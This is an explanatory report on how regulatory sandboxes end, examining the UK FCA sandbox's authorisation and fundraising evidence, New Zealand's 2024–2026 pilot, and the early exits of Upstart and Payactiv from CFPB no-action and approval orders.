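# What happens when regulatory sandboxes end: evidence from finance, energy and health, and what it implies for frontier AI

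## What a regulatory sandbox is and how one can end

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which selected firms test a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually for a fixed time and often with some rules relaxed. The product typically goes to a limited number of real customers. The firm and the regulator agree beforehand how long the test will run, what the firm must report and what would end the test early. Financial regulators ran the first schemes under this name, and authorities in energy, health care and other fields have since copied them. The exit is the point at which the special terms stop applying, whether through expiry, withdrawal, revocation or a change of law.

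The term "sandbox" comes from software. Game developers release an unfinished version to players in a closed-off space and learn from what the players do (Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong, *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products*, 2021). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, took up the idea when the Treasury asked whether such a space could work in finance. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) proposed letting firms try out products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The scheme opened in June 2016. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, 2022).

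Definitions still differ on whether a sandbox must relax any rules. The European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* describes a sandbox as a real-world test under a clause that permits exceptions to the law. The common principles that EU member states agreed in December 2026 are looser. Under these principles, exemptions "can apply" in a sandbox, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), which leaves room for schemes without any. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, runs such a scheme and calls it a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox" because taking part lifts no legal requirement.

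### Four kinds of help

What happens when a firm leaves a sandbox depends on what the regulator gave it at the start. The FCA's 2015 design included four kinds of help, and a single test can combine them.

The mildest form of sandbox support is advice, in which the regulator explains how existing rules apply to the product. A firm that follows the FCA's individual guidance can count on the FCA not to act against it. Throughout the test, the firm must meet the same requirements as a firm doing the same activity outside the sandbox, so no exemption lapses when the test ends.

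A firm with no licence needs restricted authorisation, which is a licence that covers only the test and has entry requirements scaled down to match. Once it can meet the full requirements, it asks the FCA to lift the restrictions and does not have to apply for a new licence.

A derogation, also called a waiver or exemption, is permission not to follow a named rule for a set time. It normally has a sunset, a date on which it lapses unless it is renewed. The FCA could waive its own rules but none that came from EU law. Before granting a waiver, it had to be satisfied that the rule would be unduly burdensome for the firm or would not achieve its purpose, and that the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives.

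With a no-action letter, the rule stays in force, but the regulator states that it does not intend to enforce it against the firm for the conduct described in the letter. The FCA's commitment would run from the date of the letter until the test finished or the FCA closed it. The commitment did not protect the firm against claims from its customers.

The four differ most clearly when nobody does anything on the last day. A firm that received only advice carries on as before. One with a restricted authorisation remains bound by the limits of its test, so it has a strong reason to press for a decision. A firm with a derogation must comply from the next day with the rule it was exempted from. A firm with a no-action letter can carry on, but the regulator is again free to enforce the rules against it.

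### One firm, five endings

A hypothetical start-up, Tarn, has a phone app that gives automated investment advice. A rule requires a qualified person to check each recommendation before the customer receives it. The regulator exempts Tarn from that rule for twelve months and for up to 500 customers, and the twelve months then expire.

Tarn may meet the full rules. It hires qualified staff who check every recommendation, and from month thirteen it trades like any other advice firm, with no cap on its customers.

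Tarn may instead stop, because it has run out of money or because the app gave bad advice and the regulator refused to let it go on. Stopping takes some work when a firm has customers. According to *Exit from a Sandbox and Next Steps* (Didenko, 2019), when Malaysia's central bank revokes a firm's approval, the firm must stop the service, tell customers about their rights to redress, compensate those who lost money through the test, and report back within 30 days.

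A third possibility is that the regulator grants an extension. Arizona's sandbox law, which Didenko quotes, allowed an extension only to a firm that was pursuing a licence or other authorisation, capped it at one year and required a progress report every three months. Without conditions like these, an extension only postpones the decision, and enough extensions in a row are hard to tell from a permanent exemption.

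The rule may also change for everyone. Suppose the test shows that Tarn's app makes serious mistakes no more often than human advisers. The regulator then rewrites the rule so that any firm may use approved software in place of the human check. Tarn continues doing what it did in the test, and its competitors can now do the same.

Finally, Tarn's special terms may become permanent. The regulator removes the end date from Tarn's derogation and leaves the rule itself unchanged. For Tarn, the effect is the same as a rule change, but every other adviser still pays for human checks. Under the framework that Didenko describes, the Dutch financial supervisors could conclude after an evaluation that a firm's arrangement might stay in force indefinitely, though they would also consider whether the general rules needed changing. Philipsen and colleagues explain that experiments of this kind create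 special rules for a few firms and exclude many others, which strains the legal principle of equal treatment. A regulator can defend unequal treatment more easily while it is temporary and serves to gather evidence.

### The OECD's list of exits

The best-known official list of endings is in the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a manual that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a forum of mostly wealthy countries, prepared with Croatia's economy ministry. Its diagram of exits comes from Jeník and Duff (2020), in *How to Build a Regulatory Sandbox*, a guide for financial regulators from CGAP, a group at the World Bank that works on financial services for the poor. Both make a point that is easy to miss: a "successful" test is one that ran as planned, and the regulator may still keep the product off the market. The OECD then names three outcomes that can follow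 a successful test. Set against Tarn's five endings, the two lists look like this:

| Ending for Tarn | Nearest exit in Jeník and Duff | Nearest outcome in the OECD's list |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the full rules | Licence | Approval under current licensing |
| Stops | Cease and desist, or a failed test with no second attempt | Prohibition to operate |
| Exemption extended | Other formal approval, with waivers; or a new application after a failed test | Approval conditioned on modifications |
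| Rule changes for everyone | Regulatory change | Approval conditioned on modifications |
| Special terms become permanent | No separate entry | No separate entry |

Jeník and Duff also consider the possibility that a product turns out to fall outside the regulator's remit. The firm offering it is then subject to whatever other rules cover its activity, if any.

The OECD's category "approval conditioned on modifications" is too broad to show how a sandbox ended. If a regulator reported this outcome for Tarn, readers would not know whether Tarn had received a waiver for itself alone, lawmakers had amended the law for the whole industry, or Tarn had rebuilt its app.

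Permanence is not listed separately because the OECD's definition says a sandbox is not "a permanent regulatory framework". The OECD does cover extension in its drafting advice, which recommends that the legal clause behind a sandbox state minimum and maximum test periods and any options to extend them. Yet a temporary arrangement could last under the category of "other formal approval". Jeník and Duff give the example of Kenya's Capital Markets Authority, which can authorise temporary operations until a suitable regulation exists. If nobody writes the regulation, the temporary approval has no obvious end.

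The OECD reports that sandbox tests rarely lead immediately to new regulation. In practice, they tend to change guidance and advice, though the OECD gives no figures for this. It also urges regulators to write an exit plan into the agreement with each firm, and to check before opening a sandbox that they have the legal power to carry out every exit they might need.

### Three questions for a finished sandbox

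Three questions can be put to any scheme whose tests have ended, in whatever sector.

*Did firms then face the full rules?* The answer is yes if a firm continued the tested activity and had to meet the same requirements as firms that had not been in the sandbox, including any the regulator had since amended. It is no if the firm continued on terms that those other firms could not get. A firm that closed or dropped the product counts as neither, because counting it as a yes would make a scheme in which many firms failed look strict.

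*Did lessons change the rules for everyone?* This is regulatory learning, the use of what a test showed to change, confirm or repeal rules or guidance that apply to everyone. The answer is yes only if a rule or piece of guidance applies beyond the sandbox and a document ties it to the test. An exit report, which is written at the end of a test to record what happened, is not enough on its own. A rule change that came after the test is not enough either, since regulators amend rules for many reasons. Confirming an existing rule does count. If Tarn's test had shown that human checkers catch dangerous errors, and the regulator had kept the rule and published that reason, the industry would have learned something even though no rule changed.

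A temporary exemption has become permanent if selected firms keep their special terms with no end date. It has not become permanent if the terms lapsed, the regulator revoked them, or a general rule open to all replaced them. An extension to a new fixed date leaves the outcome undecided, and it then depends partly on who can refuse the next extension. Schemes that offered only advice granted no exemptions, so the question does not apply to them.

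### Why the results are hard to read

Regulators choose sandbox firms that look promising. The FCA asked applicants for a genuinely new product, a good prospect of benefit to consumers, and evidence that they had put resources into developing the product and understanding the rules. These are sensible entry tests, but they also favour firms that would probably have done well without the sandbox.

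Comparing the survival rates of firms inside and outside a sandbox can be misleading. Suppose 100 firms apply, of which 40 are strong and 60 weak. Strong firms have an 80% chance of surviving three years and weak ones a 20% chance, whether or not they enter the sandbox. The regulator admits 15 strong firms and 5 weak ones. Of these, 12 strong firms and 1 weak one survive, or 65% of the 20 admitted. The 80 firms left outside include 25 strong and 55 weak, of which 20 and 11 survive, or 39% of the total. The sandbox firms' survival rate is 26 percentage points higher only because the regulator selected a larger share of strong firms.

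*More than one fifth of fintechs in the UK regulators sandbox have collapsed*, by the market-research firm eMarketer, compares a 22% failure rate among firms in the FCA's sandbox with a 60% rate among new UK businesses in their first three years. But the FCA had selected the sandbox firms, and those in later groups had had less time to fail.

A second distortion, survivorship, arises when failed firms are left out of the count. If 12 of the 13 survivors among the 20 admitted firms now hold a full licence, someone who surveys only the firms still trading will report that 92% reached the full rules, while the share of all entrants is 60%. Secrecy makes it harder to find out how many firms entered. Arizona's law kept the records that firms submitted to the sandbox out of public view, and the Dutch supervisors said they would report on theirs only in anonymous form, as Didenko notes.

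A comparison group helps correct for selection bias, but sandboxes seldom have one. Philipsen and colleagues contrast sandboxes with experiments in which a government tests a new rule on part of a sector and keeps the rest under the old rule as a control. A regulator that admits firms case by case, on merit, has no such control, so researchers have to construct one afterwards.

Two studies of the UK sandbox reached conflicting results on whether it helped firms. Hellmann and colleagues paired 46 sandbox start-ups with 46 others from the same industries and founding years. The sandbox firms were larger, averaging 22 employees against 11, but they did no better after entry than before it, which suggests that the FCA had mostly picked stronger firms. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter later, so the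 FCA had selected both groups. Entrants raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to differences in the statistical models. Their fundraising comparison also included only 38 sandbox firms, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

Both teams measured firms' commercial success, but a firm can raise a lot of money without ever meeting the full rules. Finding out whether firms met those rules requires tracking their licences. Even then, the results may not apply to other firms, because regulators choose which ones enter the sandbox. If the 20 firms a regulator picked managed to comply, the 80 it turned away might not have. It is easier to establish whether a rule changed or an exemption lost its end date, because laws and rulebooks are usually public, but it is harder to show that the test caused the change.

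## The UK financial sandbox: from restricted to full authorisation

Hellmann and colleagues count more companies in the FCA's sandbox than in any other. Nearly all the start-ups that the FCA accepted in the first year needed a restricted authorisation before they could test. These firms come under the full rules when the FCA lifts the limits on their licences. The FCA has explained this process but has published little about how many firms have had their limits lifted, and most of the available figures are its own.

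### How a firm goes through the sandbox

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five criteria for admission. An applicant must show that it carries out or supports financial business in the UK, that its proposal is new and would benefit consumers, and that it needs a live test and is ready to run one. A successful applicant gets a case officer, who helps it write a testing plan. The plan sets the volume of business the firm may do and the safeguards for its customers. The firm must also have an exit plan, so that it can close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

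The FCA then grants the firm a restricted authorisation with legally binding limits, for example on the number or type of customers (FCA, *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate*, 2019).

Some start-ups could not qualify even for a small test. Those that wanted to underwrite insurance often failed to meet the initial requirements for insurers, though they could become intermediaries instead and let an established insurer carry the risk. Start-ups planning to run a trading venue needed substantial capital and stress-tested systems from the first day. The firms furthest from meeting the full rules therefore tended to drop out or change their business model before testing began, which makes it less surprising that most of the others later won full authorisation.

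During the test, customers often have more protection than the ordinary rules require. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its market value interest-free. The FCA required this firm to hold more capital than normal. Another firm generated financial advice automatically and told customers not to act on it until a qualified adviser had confirmed that it suited them. A firm that leaves the sandbox may therefore lose some obligations as it takes on others.

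After six months the firm submits a final report on the results and its next steps. According to Cornelli and colleagues, it then has three options. It can ask the FCA to vary its permission so that it can continue the business it tested, take legal advice and agree with the FCA that it needs no authorisation, or rethink the business.

Laka sells bicycle insurance. Its customers paid at the end of each month, based on the claims settled that month, and Laka capped the bill so that they knew the most they could owe. The FCA first gave Laka an informal view on which of its activities needed a licence, and then a restricted authorisation. By 2019 Laka had full authorisation and was selling on a larger scale.

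### What the FCA counted in 2017 and 2019

The FCA then admitted firms in batches, called cohorts, and the 2017 review covers the first two. The FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50 firms, of which 41 had tested or were testing. The other nine never began, some because they could not sign up a partner. Banks refused accounts to several sandbox firms, particularly payment firms and those using distributed ledger technology (DLT), the shared record-keeping behind cryptocurrencies. A firm without a bank account might not meet the conditions for a licence.

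By October 2017, three-quarters of the firms in the first cohort had completed a test. The FCA reported that around 90% of these firms were "continuing toward a wider market launch", and that the majority of firms with a restricted authorisation had gone on to receive full authorisation. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers signed up.

The 90% figure is based on few firms. The first cohort had 24, of which about 18 completed a test and about 16 were heading for a launch, or two-thirds of those accepted. The figure also measures only the intention to launch, so it doesn't show whether a firm did launch, under what licence, or how long it lasted. Any product launched may also have differed from the one tested, since around a third of the first-cohort firms that tested changed their business model significantly afterwards. "Majority" is even less precise, because it could mean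 anything from just over half to nearly all.

By April 2019, 47 firms had completed tests. Again, around 90% had continued with their product straight afterwards, and this time the FCA also reported that almost all of these were still in business. It said that 41 firms had obtained a restricted authorisation, or a change to an existing one, in order to test, but not how many of them later had their restrictions lifted. The headline total of 101 "authorisations or variations of permissions" does not show this either, because it appears to be the sum of those 41 firms and 60 others that were authorised after help from a different FCA service.

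According to the same report, the FCA's innovation services cut the time to authorisation by about 40%. For sandbox firms, that estimate is based on small samples and excludes the weeks of help a firm receives before applying for its licence.

The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its innovation services since 2014, describes what happened to individual firms. Globacap, which helps smaller businesses raise capital, launched its platform after the test and kept growing. NowCM bought Nivaura, which automates the issue of bonds and similar instruments. Individual examples cannot establish a success rate, and a sentence such as "the firm continues to grow its business" does not show what licence the firm holds. The FCA referred to a "majority" in 2017 without giving a number, and does not appear to have published a count of fully authorised sandbox firms since. Outsiders could compile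 one, because the FCA publishes the names of sandbox firms and keeps a public register of authorised ones.

### Applications and acceptances up to 2026

Figures on entry to the sandbox are much fuller. In May 2026 the FCA answered a freedom-of-information request with numbers for the whole life of the scheme (*Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025*, 2026).

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
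|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 7 (2016 to 2021) | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After cohort 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

By March 2026, the FCA had accepted 202 to 206 firms out of 823 to 866 applications. These figures are ranges because the two periods that begin in 2023 overlap.

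Acceptances fell sharply after 2021, when the FCA replaced cohorts with applications at any time of year. The figures may overstate the drop, because the FCA adds a firm to its public list only once the firm starts testing, and some applications were still awaiting a decision when it compiled them. Pending applications could matter most in the latest year, when applications nearly tripled and acceptances fell slightly.

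The FCA's counts of acceptances are also inconsistent. Its reply *Freedom of Information* (2019) reported 135 acceptances over the first five cohorts, but its 2026 figures give 131 for the same cohorts. Cornelli and colleagues found 118 firms on the public lists.

Many accepted firms never test. In the first two cohorts, 41 of 50 tested, but the ten-year review gives much lower shares for two groups. Only 44% of accepted firms in wholesale markets tested, as did 25% of accepted firms that wanted to turn shares in investment funds into digital tokens. A firm that never tests has no test to exit, so the number that could have moved from a restricted to a full authorisation is well below 200.

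### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

The two studies that disagree about the sandbox's benefits both looked at fundraising. Cornelli and colleagues, most of them at the Bank for International Settlements, followed 56 firms from the first five cohorts, quarter by quarter, from 2014 to mid-2019. In simplified form, their main equation is:

log(1 + money raised) = β × entered + firm effect + quarter effect + error

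The term "entered" is 0 until a firm joins the sandbox and 1 from then on. The firm effect controls for a firm's constant traits, such as its industry, and the quarter effect controls for changes that affect every firm at once. β measures how much a firm's fundraising changed when it entered, compared with firms that had not yet entered. The estimate was about 0.15, hence the 15% gain, or about $700,000 on an average deal.

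The percentage is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the unit of money. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. An increase from nothing to $1 million then adds 0.7 to the logarithm if amounts are in millions of dollars, but 13.8 if they are in dollars. The second measure, the chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter, doesn't depend on the unit. It averaged 6.1%, and entering the sandbox increased it by 3.1 percentage points.

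The gain appeared in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and faded after about two years. It was larger for small and young firms, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors took the FCA's acceptance as a sign of quality, and that case officers saved firms some of the cost of working out the rules. Since the gain began before a six-month test could finish, admission probably explains more of it than anything that happened at exit.

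Hellmann and colleagues, at Oxford, estimated separately how firms that were ever in the sandbox differed from similar firms outside it, and how they changed after entry. Sandbox firms were 4.6 percentage points more likely than their matches to raise money in a given quarter. After entry, that likelihood fell by 1.4 points, a change that was not statistically significant. The 95% interval implied by the published figures runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. This range includes the 3.1-point rise found in the other study, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

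The choice of comparison group does not explain the rest of the disagreement, because both teams compared sandbox firms with later entrants and with outsiders. When Cornelli and colleagues matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 outsiders of similar age, location and industry, they again found a gain of about 15%. When Hellmann and colleagues compared sandbox firms with later entrants, they again found no gain. The time span may explain some of the difference. Hellmann and colleagues followed firms for up to three years after entry, and an effect that fades after two years would look smaller in a three-year average. They themselves cite a difference in statistical method. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with traits such as a firm's age and location, while Hellmann and colleagues only controlled for those traits.

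Hellmann and colleagues did find gains for the wider industry. They counted sandbox entries by industry and quarter, then looked at start-ups outside the sandbox in the same industries. More start-ups had formed two to three quarters after a sandbox entry, and more had raised money after four. One possible reason is imitation, since once the FCA has accepted a new method from one firm, rivals can expect it to accept the same method from them. Another is that the FCA picked firms from industries that were already about to grow quickly. The team compared each industry with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between industries but not the effect of a boom that was just starting. They also tested nine time lags for each of the two outcomes and highlighted three of the 18 estimates as significant, one of them only weakly, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

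### How many firms survived

*FCA Regulatory Sandbox*, a ScaleUp Institute profile of the scheme, states that about 80% of accepted firms were still operating, against 57% of rejected applicants. Both figures come from the FCA's 2019 report, but they cover different groups. The 80% includes every firm that had successfully tested by 2019, even recent ones, while the 57% includes only applicants the FCA had rejected from the first cohort, about two years earlier. For firms accepted into that cohort, the FCA's figure was 76%, which narrows the gap from 23 percentage points to 19.

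The FCA says the 76% is based on 24 firms, although 18 out of 24 is 75% and 19 is 79%. With 24 firms accepted and 45 rejected, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is also wide, running from 3 points in favour of the rejected firms to 41 points in favour of the accepted ones. The FCA measured whether firms were active in the UK, so a foreign applicant that stayed in its home country after a rejection could count as a failure even if its business did well. Selection bias also favours the accepted firms.

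The 22% closure rate that eMarketer published in 2021 is also second-hand. *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* (Chatenay, 2021) credits it to the news site AltFi and gives the total as 108 entries over six cohorts. Closure rates varied widely between cohorts. In the second, nine of 24 firms (38%) had shut down, compared with five of 29 (17%) in the fourth, though the fourth had entered a year later. The article takes its 60% benchmark from a business incubator's blog post.

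*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the funding study, provides more careful evidence. It reports that entering the sandbox had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting. This supports the direction of the FCA's figures, but a surviving company may still have dropped the product it tested or moved to a business that needs no licence.

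According to the ScaleUp Institute's updated profile, 60% of firms that completed testing made "positive progress", such as new funding or a product launch. This newer figure appears to come from pilots of a different scheme, the FCA's Digital Sandbox, which gives firms data and tools for developing early-stage products.

### Which rules or guidance changed

The best candidate for regulatory learning is the FCA's guidance on cryptoassets, which explains which digital tokens and related services fall under its rules. By 2019 the FCA had accepted 135 proposals, 52 of which used distributed ledger technology (DLT), and it wrote that its work with firms in this area had "informed" the guidance, then still out for consultation. Because the guidance applies to every firm and the FCA itself linked it to the sandbox, it counts as a lesson that reached the whole market. However, the evidence for that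 link is weak, because the FCA did not name any test that changed the guidance or any passage that changed as a result. The guidance also clarified where existing rules applied without changing them.

Other examples are weaker. The FCA turned some informal answers to firms into general guidance, but those answers came from its Advice Unit, a separate service for firms that offer automated advice. In the sandbox, Notabene tested software that helps crypto businesses comply with the "Travel Rule" on exchanging data about transfers. The FCA then held a roundtable on the results. The outcome it reports is that Notabene still helps firms comply, in the UK and abroad.

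The first year also exposed a possible fault in the rules, since start-ups could not meet the entry requirements for insurers and trading venues even on a small scale. In its 2017 review, the FCA invited such firms to talk to its staff before applying but proposed no change to the requirements.

### New Zealand's pilot and the jump to a full licence

A similar finding led New Zealand's regulator, the Financial Markets Authority (FMA), to plan a new kind of licence. The FMA launched a sandbox pilot in December 2024 and published its review on 27 May 2026. It interviewed nine of the 24 applicants and admitted six (Libatique, 2026, *FMA draws on sandbox lessons to build a two-year fintech plan*). Several of the six obtained temporary exemptions or no-action letters, and all six told the FMA that the programme was useful.

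Only one firm is publicly known to have reached the market. Chmiel (2026), in *Frustration With Uncertainty, Cost*, identifies it as ECDD Holdings, which issues a stablecoin, a digital token whose value follows the New Zealand dollar. ECDD received the pilot's first exemption and licence in December 2025. In March 2026 the FMA declared that the stablecoin was not a financial product. Within about ten days, the group's Australian owner was reportedly trying to sell the stablecoin business, which had not found a buyer by late May.

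ECDD originally proposed a coin that was backed by interest-earning deposits and would pay a yield, according to the *FMA FinTech Regulatory Sandbox report* (2026) by MinterEllisonRuddWatts, the law firm that advised five of the six participants. The declaration the FMA (2026) announced covers a version that pays no yield. It also covers only ECDD's coin, not stablecoins in general, so a rival issuer would presumably need its own declaration. Unless the declaration has an end date, it gives ECDD's coin a lasting special status, which a restricted authorisation in the UK does not provide.

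One launch from six firms is an interim result. When the pilot began, the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts expected tests to last 12 to 24 months (*FMA announces fintech sandbox participants*). The FMA named the six firms in April 2025, so some could still be testing in 2027.

The FMA's chief executive, Samantha Barrass, said that participants had expressed "frustration with uncertainty, cost, and the steep transition to full licensing". The FMA concluded that uniform requirements written for established companies can keep start-ups out of the market. It now plans an "on-ramp" licence, with restrictions that relax over time (Kirui, 2026, *New Zealand Regulator to Broaden FinTech Sandbox, Develop New “On-Ramp” License*). The law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, whose clients stand to benefit, calls this the pilot's most consequential result.

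The FCA's restricted authorisation had offered a similar step from the start. New Zealand's regulator drew a more explicit lesson from its tests than the FCA did from its work on cryptoassets, because it named both the obstacle and the remedy. In May 2026 the new licence was still only planned, as part of a work programme due to run for another 18 to 24 months.

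## Upstart and Payactiv: two US firms that gave up their special terms early

UK firms leave the FCA's sandbox when the regulator lifts the limits on their licences. Two US companies, Upstart and Payactiv, instead asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces consumer-finance law, to withdraw protection it had given them. Upstart, which supplies banks with an AI model for deciding who gets a loan, had a no-action letter. Payactiv, which lets workers draw earned wages before payday, had a safe harbour, which protected it from liability as long as it kept to stated conditions. Both left in June 2022, saying they wanted to change their products without waiting for the CFPB to review the changes.

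### What Upstart received

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits, but it was hard to say how the act applied to Upstart. By 2020 the firm's model used more than 800 variables, including education and work history, according to its application for a second letter (Upstart, 2020). A model that is not given an applicant's race can still reject one racial group more often, because education and work history differ between groups. Whether the difference is lawful can depend on whether a legitimate business need explains it and whether a less discriminatory model would meet that need. Upstart argued that lenders could not be sure how much analysis would satisfy the law.

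In September 2017 the CFPB (2017) sent Upstart a letter saying that its staff had "no present intention to recommend" action against the firm under the act. The letter lasted three years and covered only the model that Upstart had described, and only its use for unsecured loans. Staff could revoke it for any reason, including a change to the product's material features. The CFPB added that the letter was not a waiver or a safe harbour and did not bind courts or other agencies, so others could still try to enforce the act against Upstart.

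The CFPB went further in its letter of 30 November 2020. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues New No Action Letter to Upstart* (2020), the agency itself now made the promise, not only its staff, and extended it to cover the CFPB's power to act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In return, Upstart had to test its model regularly for worse results among protected groups, research less discriminatory alternatives and give the CFPB access to the software code behind this work. It also had to notify the CFPB before making any significant change to the model.

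The duty to give notice was bound to cause trouble because the model changed often. Upstart had released nine major versions since 2014, or about one every eight months. At that pace, a three-year letter would have to cover four or five new versions. Upstart had told the CFPB in its application that it planned more improvements, so both sides could foresee the problem.

The evidence that the model helped borrowers came from Upstart, which reported that in 2019 the model approved 44% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 4.79 percentage points lower. A year earlier the figures were 27% and 3.57 points. The traditional model was hypothetical. Upstart built it from its own approximation of the variables that simple lending models use, so the size of the gain depends partly on how good that model was.

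### Eight weeks from notice to exit

On 13 April 2022 Upstart notified the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables to its model. The CFPB replied that it needed time to evaluate them rigorously. Assas (2022), in *Fintech Legal Report*, describes what followed. On 24 May the CFPB announced that it was replacing the office that handled no-action letters, whose programmes it now considered ineffective. On 27 May Upstart asked the CFPB to cut the term of its no-action letter from 36 months to 18, so that it would end on 30 May. The CFPB treated this as a request to terminate the letter and granted it on 8 June.

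Accounts of the letter's original term differ. Payments Dive reports 24 months. Assas reports 36 months, citing the termination order, and Consumer Finance Monitor reported the same term when the CFPB issued the letter. Upstart therefore gave up half of its protected time, rather than the quarter that a 24-month term would imply.

Upstart said it had to keep its risk models accurate "during a period of significant economic change" and noted that the CFPB was moving away from arrangements with individual companies. In the termination order, quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor, the CFPB wrote that it had never done the analysis needed to decide whether Upstart's model broke the law. It said that keeping the letter in force would require closer monitoring and more staff time, because the public might mistake the letter for an endorsement. The CFPB agreed with Upstart that such a review would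 prevent the company from making quick decisions about its model.

These accounts are compatible, but they do not establish Upstart's main motive. The company had waited six weeks for a review when it asked to give up the letter, three days after the CFPB announced the end of the office responsible for it. The delay made the letter more burdensome to keep, and the announcement probably reduced its value.

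The CFPB later gave a different account in its *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025). It wrote that Upstart had to apply for a modification of the letter before changing its model, and that Upstart did apply but the CFPB had too little time to review the application. According to the 2022 accounts, the letter required notice of changes, and the modification Upstart applied for was the shorter term.

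The underlying problem would have remained under any leadership. A promise not to enforce the law against a model makes sense only if the regulator knows roughly what the model does, and new variables can introduce discrimination that earlier tests missed. If the regulator reviews each new version, the firm has to wait, and if it doesn't, the promise covers a model that nobody outside the firm has examined. Regulators of AI medical devices that change after approval face a similar choice.

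One solution would have been to tie the relief to test results instead of a particular version. Upstart could then have switched to a new version at once if that version treated protected groups no worse than the old one on tests agreed beforehand. The CFPB already required much of this testing. But the two sides would have had to agree on which tests counted, and a separate audit of Upstart suggests this is difficult.

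### What Upstart faced after the letter

The audit came out of a dispute with civil-rights groups over Upstart's use of data on applicants' education. In a private agreement of December 2020, published by the civil-rights legal organisation NAACP LDF (2020), Upstart promised an outside auditor access to data and documents. According to the CFPB's 2025 policy statement, the auditor found that the model produced "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. A disparity does not by itself prove a violation, because a lender may be able to justify it. Upstart and the auditor could not agree on how to judge compliance, and the auditor ended the arrangement.

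From June 2022 Upstart was subject to the same fair-lending law as its competitors, and the CFPB was again free to enforce it, which increased Upstart's legal risk. The duties that came with the letter also ended, including advance notice of model changes and access to code, so the CFPB could routinely see less of Upstart's model. Upstart promised to keep testing every loan application for fairness and every model update before release, but this commitment was now voluntary.

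Upstart stayed in the same business, expanding its car lending and starting to offer loans secured on homes. In 2021 its partner banks had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. Revenue later fell, and Upstart (2024) reported $514 million for 2023, down 39% on the year before. Interest rates had risen sharply, which hurts any company that arranges loans, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of losing the letter.

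Upstart then faced the full rules, but nobody established whether its model complied with them. There is also no clear lesson for other lenders. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule that reshaped its approach to enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Kaplinsky's *CFPB Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Compliance* (2026). Two months later the CFPB withdrew guidance from 2020 on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups because it no longer fitted the amended regulation, as CU Times' *CFPB Rescinds Guidance on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) reports. These changes came about four years after Upstart's exit and under different leadership. Without a document linking them to Upstart's tests, they do not count as regulatory learning.

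### Payactiv's order and its end

Payactiv contracts with employers to let workers draw wages they have earned before payday, which the industry calls earned wage access. For example, a worker who has earned $300 by the middle of a pay period can draw $100 of it immediately, and Payactiv recovers the $100 from the next paycheck through payroll.

The legal question is whether the $100 is a loan. If it is, the Truth in Lending Act can require the provider to disclose the cost as lenders do, including as an annual rate, which makes small fees look large. Payactiv charged $1 for a day's access. The average amount that workers drew through employer-linked services in 2022 was $107, and a $1 fee for receiving that amount a week early works out at about 49% a year.

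In November 2020 the CFPB issued an advisory opinion that such services were not credit if they met certain conditions, including that the worker paid nothing. It invited providers that charged fees to apply for individual approval. Payactiv applied, and on 30 December 2020 the CFPB approved its $1 product for two years.

This approval looked stronger than Upstart's letter. The CFPB had concluded that the product was not credit, and the order gave Payactiv a safe harbour from liability under the Truth in Lending Act, while Upstart had only a promise about enforcement. Its reach is less certain, because the CFPB wrote in 2025 that such approvals had never been able to bind states or private plaintiffs.

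The order ended after 18 months. On 3 June 2022 the CFPB told Payactiv that it was considering terminating the order because the company had wrongly suggested that the agency endorsed its products. On 21 June Payactiv replied that it planned to change its fees. The order covered only the existing product, so any new fee model would have required an amendment. Payactiv instead asked the CFPB to terminate the order because it wanted "to make material changes to its program without CFPB review", according to the order as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022). The CFPB did so on 30 June.

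Payactiv disputed the impression that it had misled anyone. In American Banker's *CFPB terminates Payactiv's sandbox approval order*, the company says that it had worked with the CFPB on its wording, and that early in 2021 it had stopped calling itself "CFPB-approved" and had since referred to an "approval order from CFPB". It says it left to offer workers more free options quickly.

Payactiv announced that it was dropping its access fees and keeping an optional charge for faster delivery. On this account, the order stood in the way of a change that favoured workers. But the CFPB had threatened to revoke the order 18 days before Payactiv asked to leave, which gave the company good reason to go voluntarily. The change in fees is well documented, but it does not show that Payactiv would have left without the threat.

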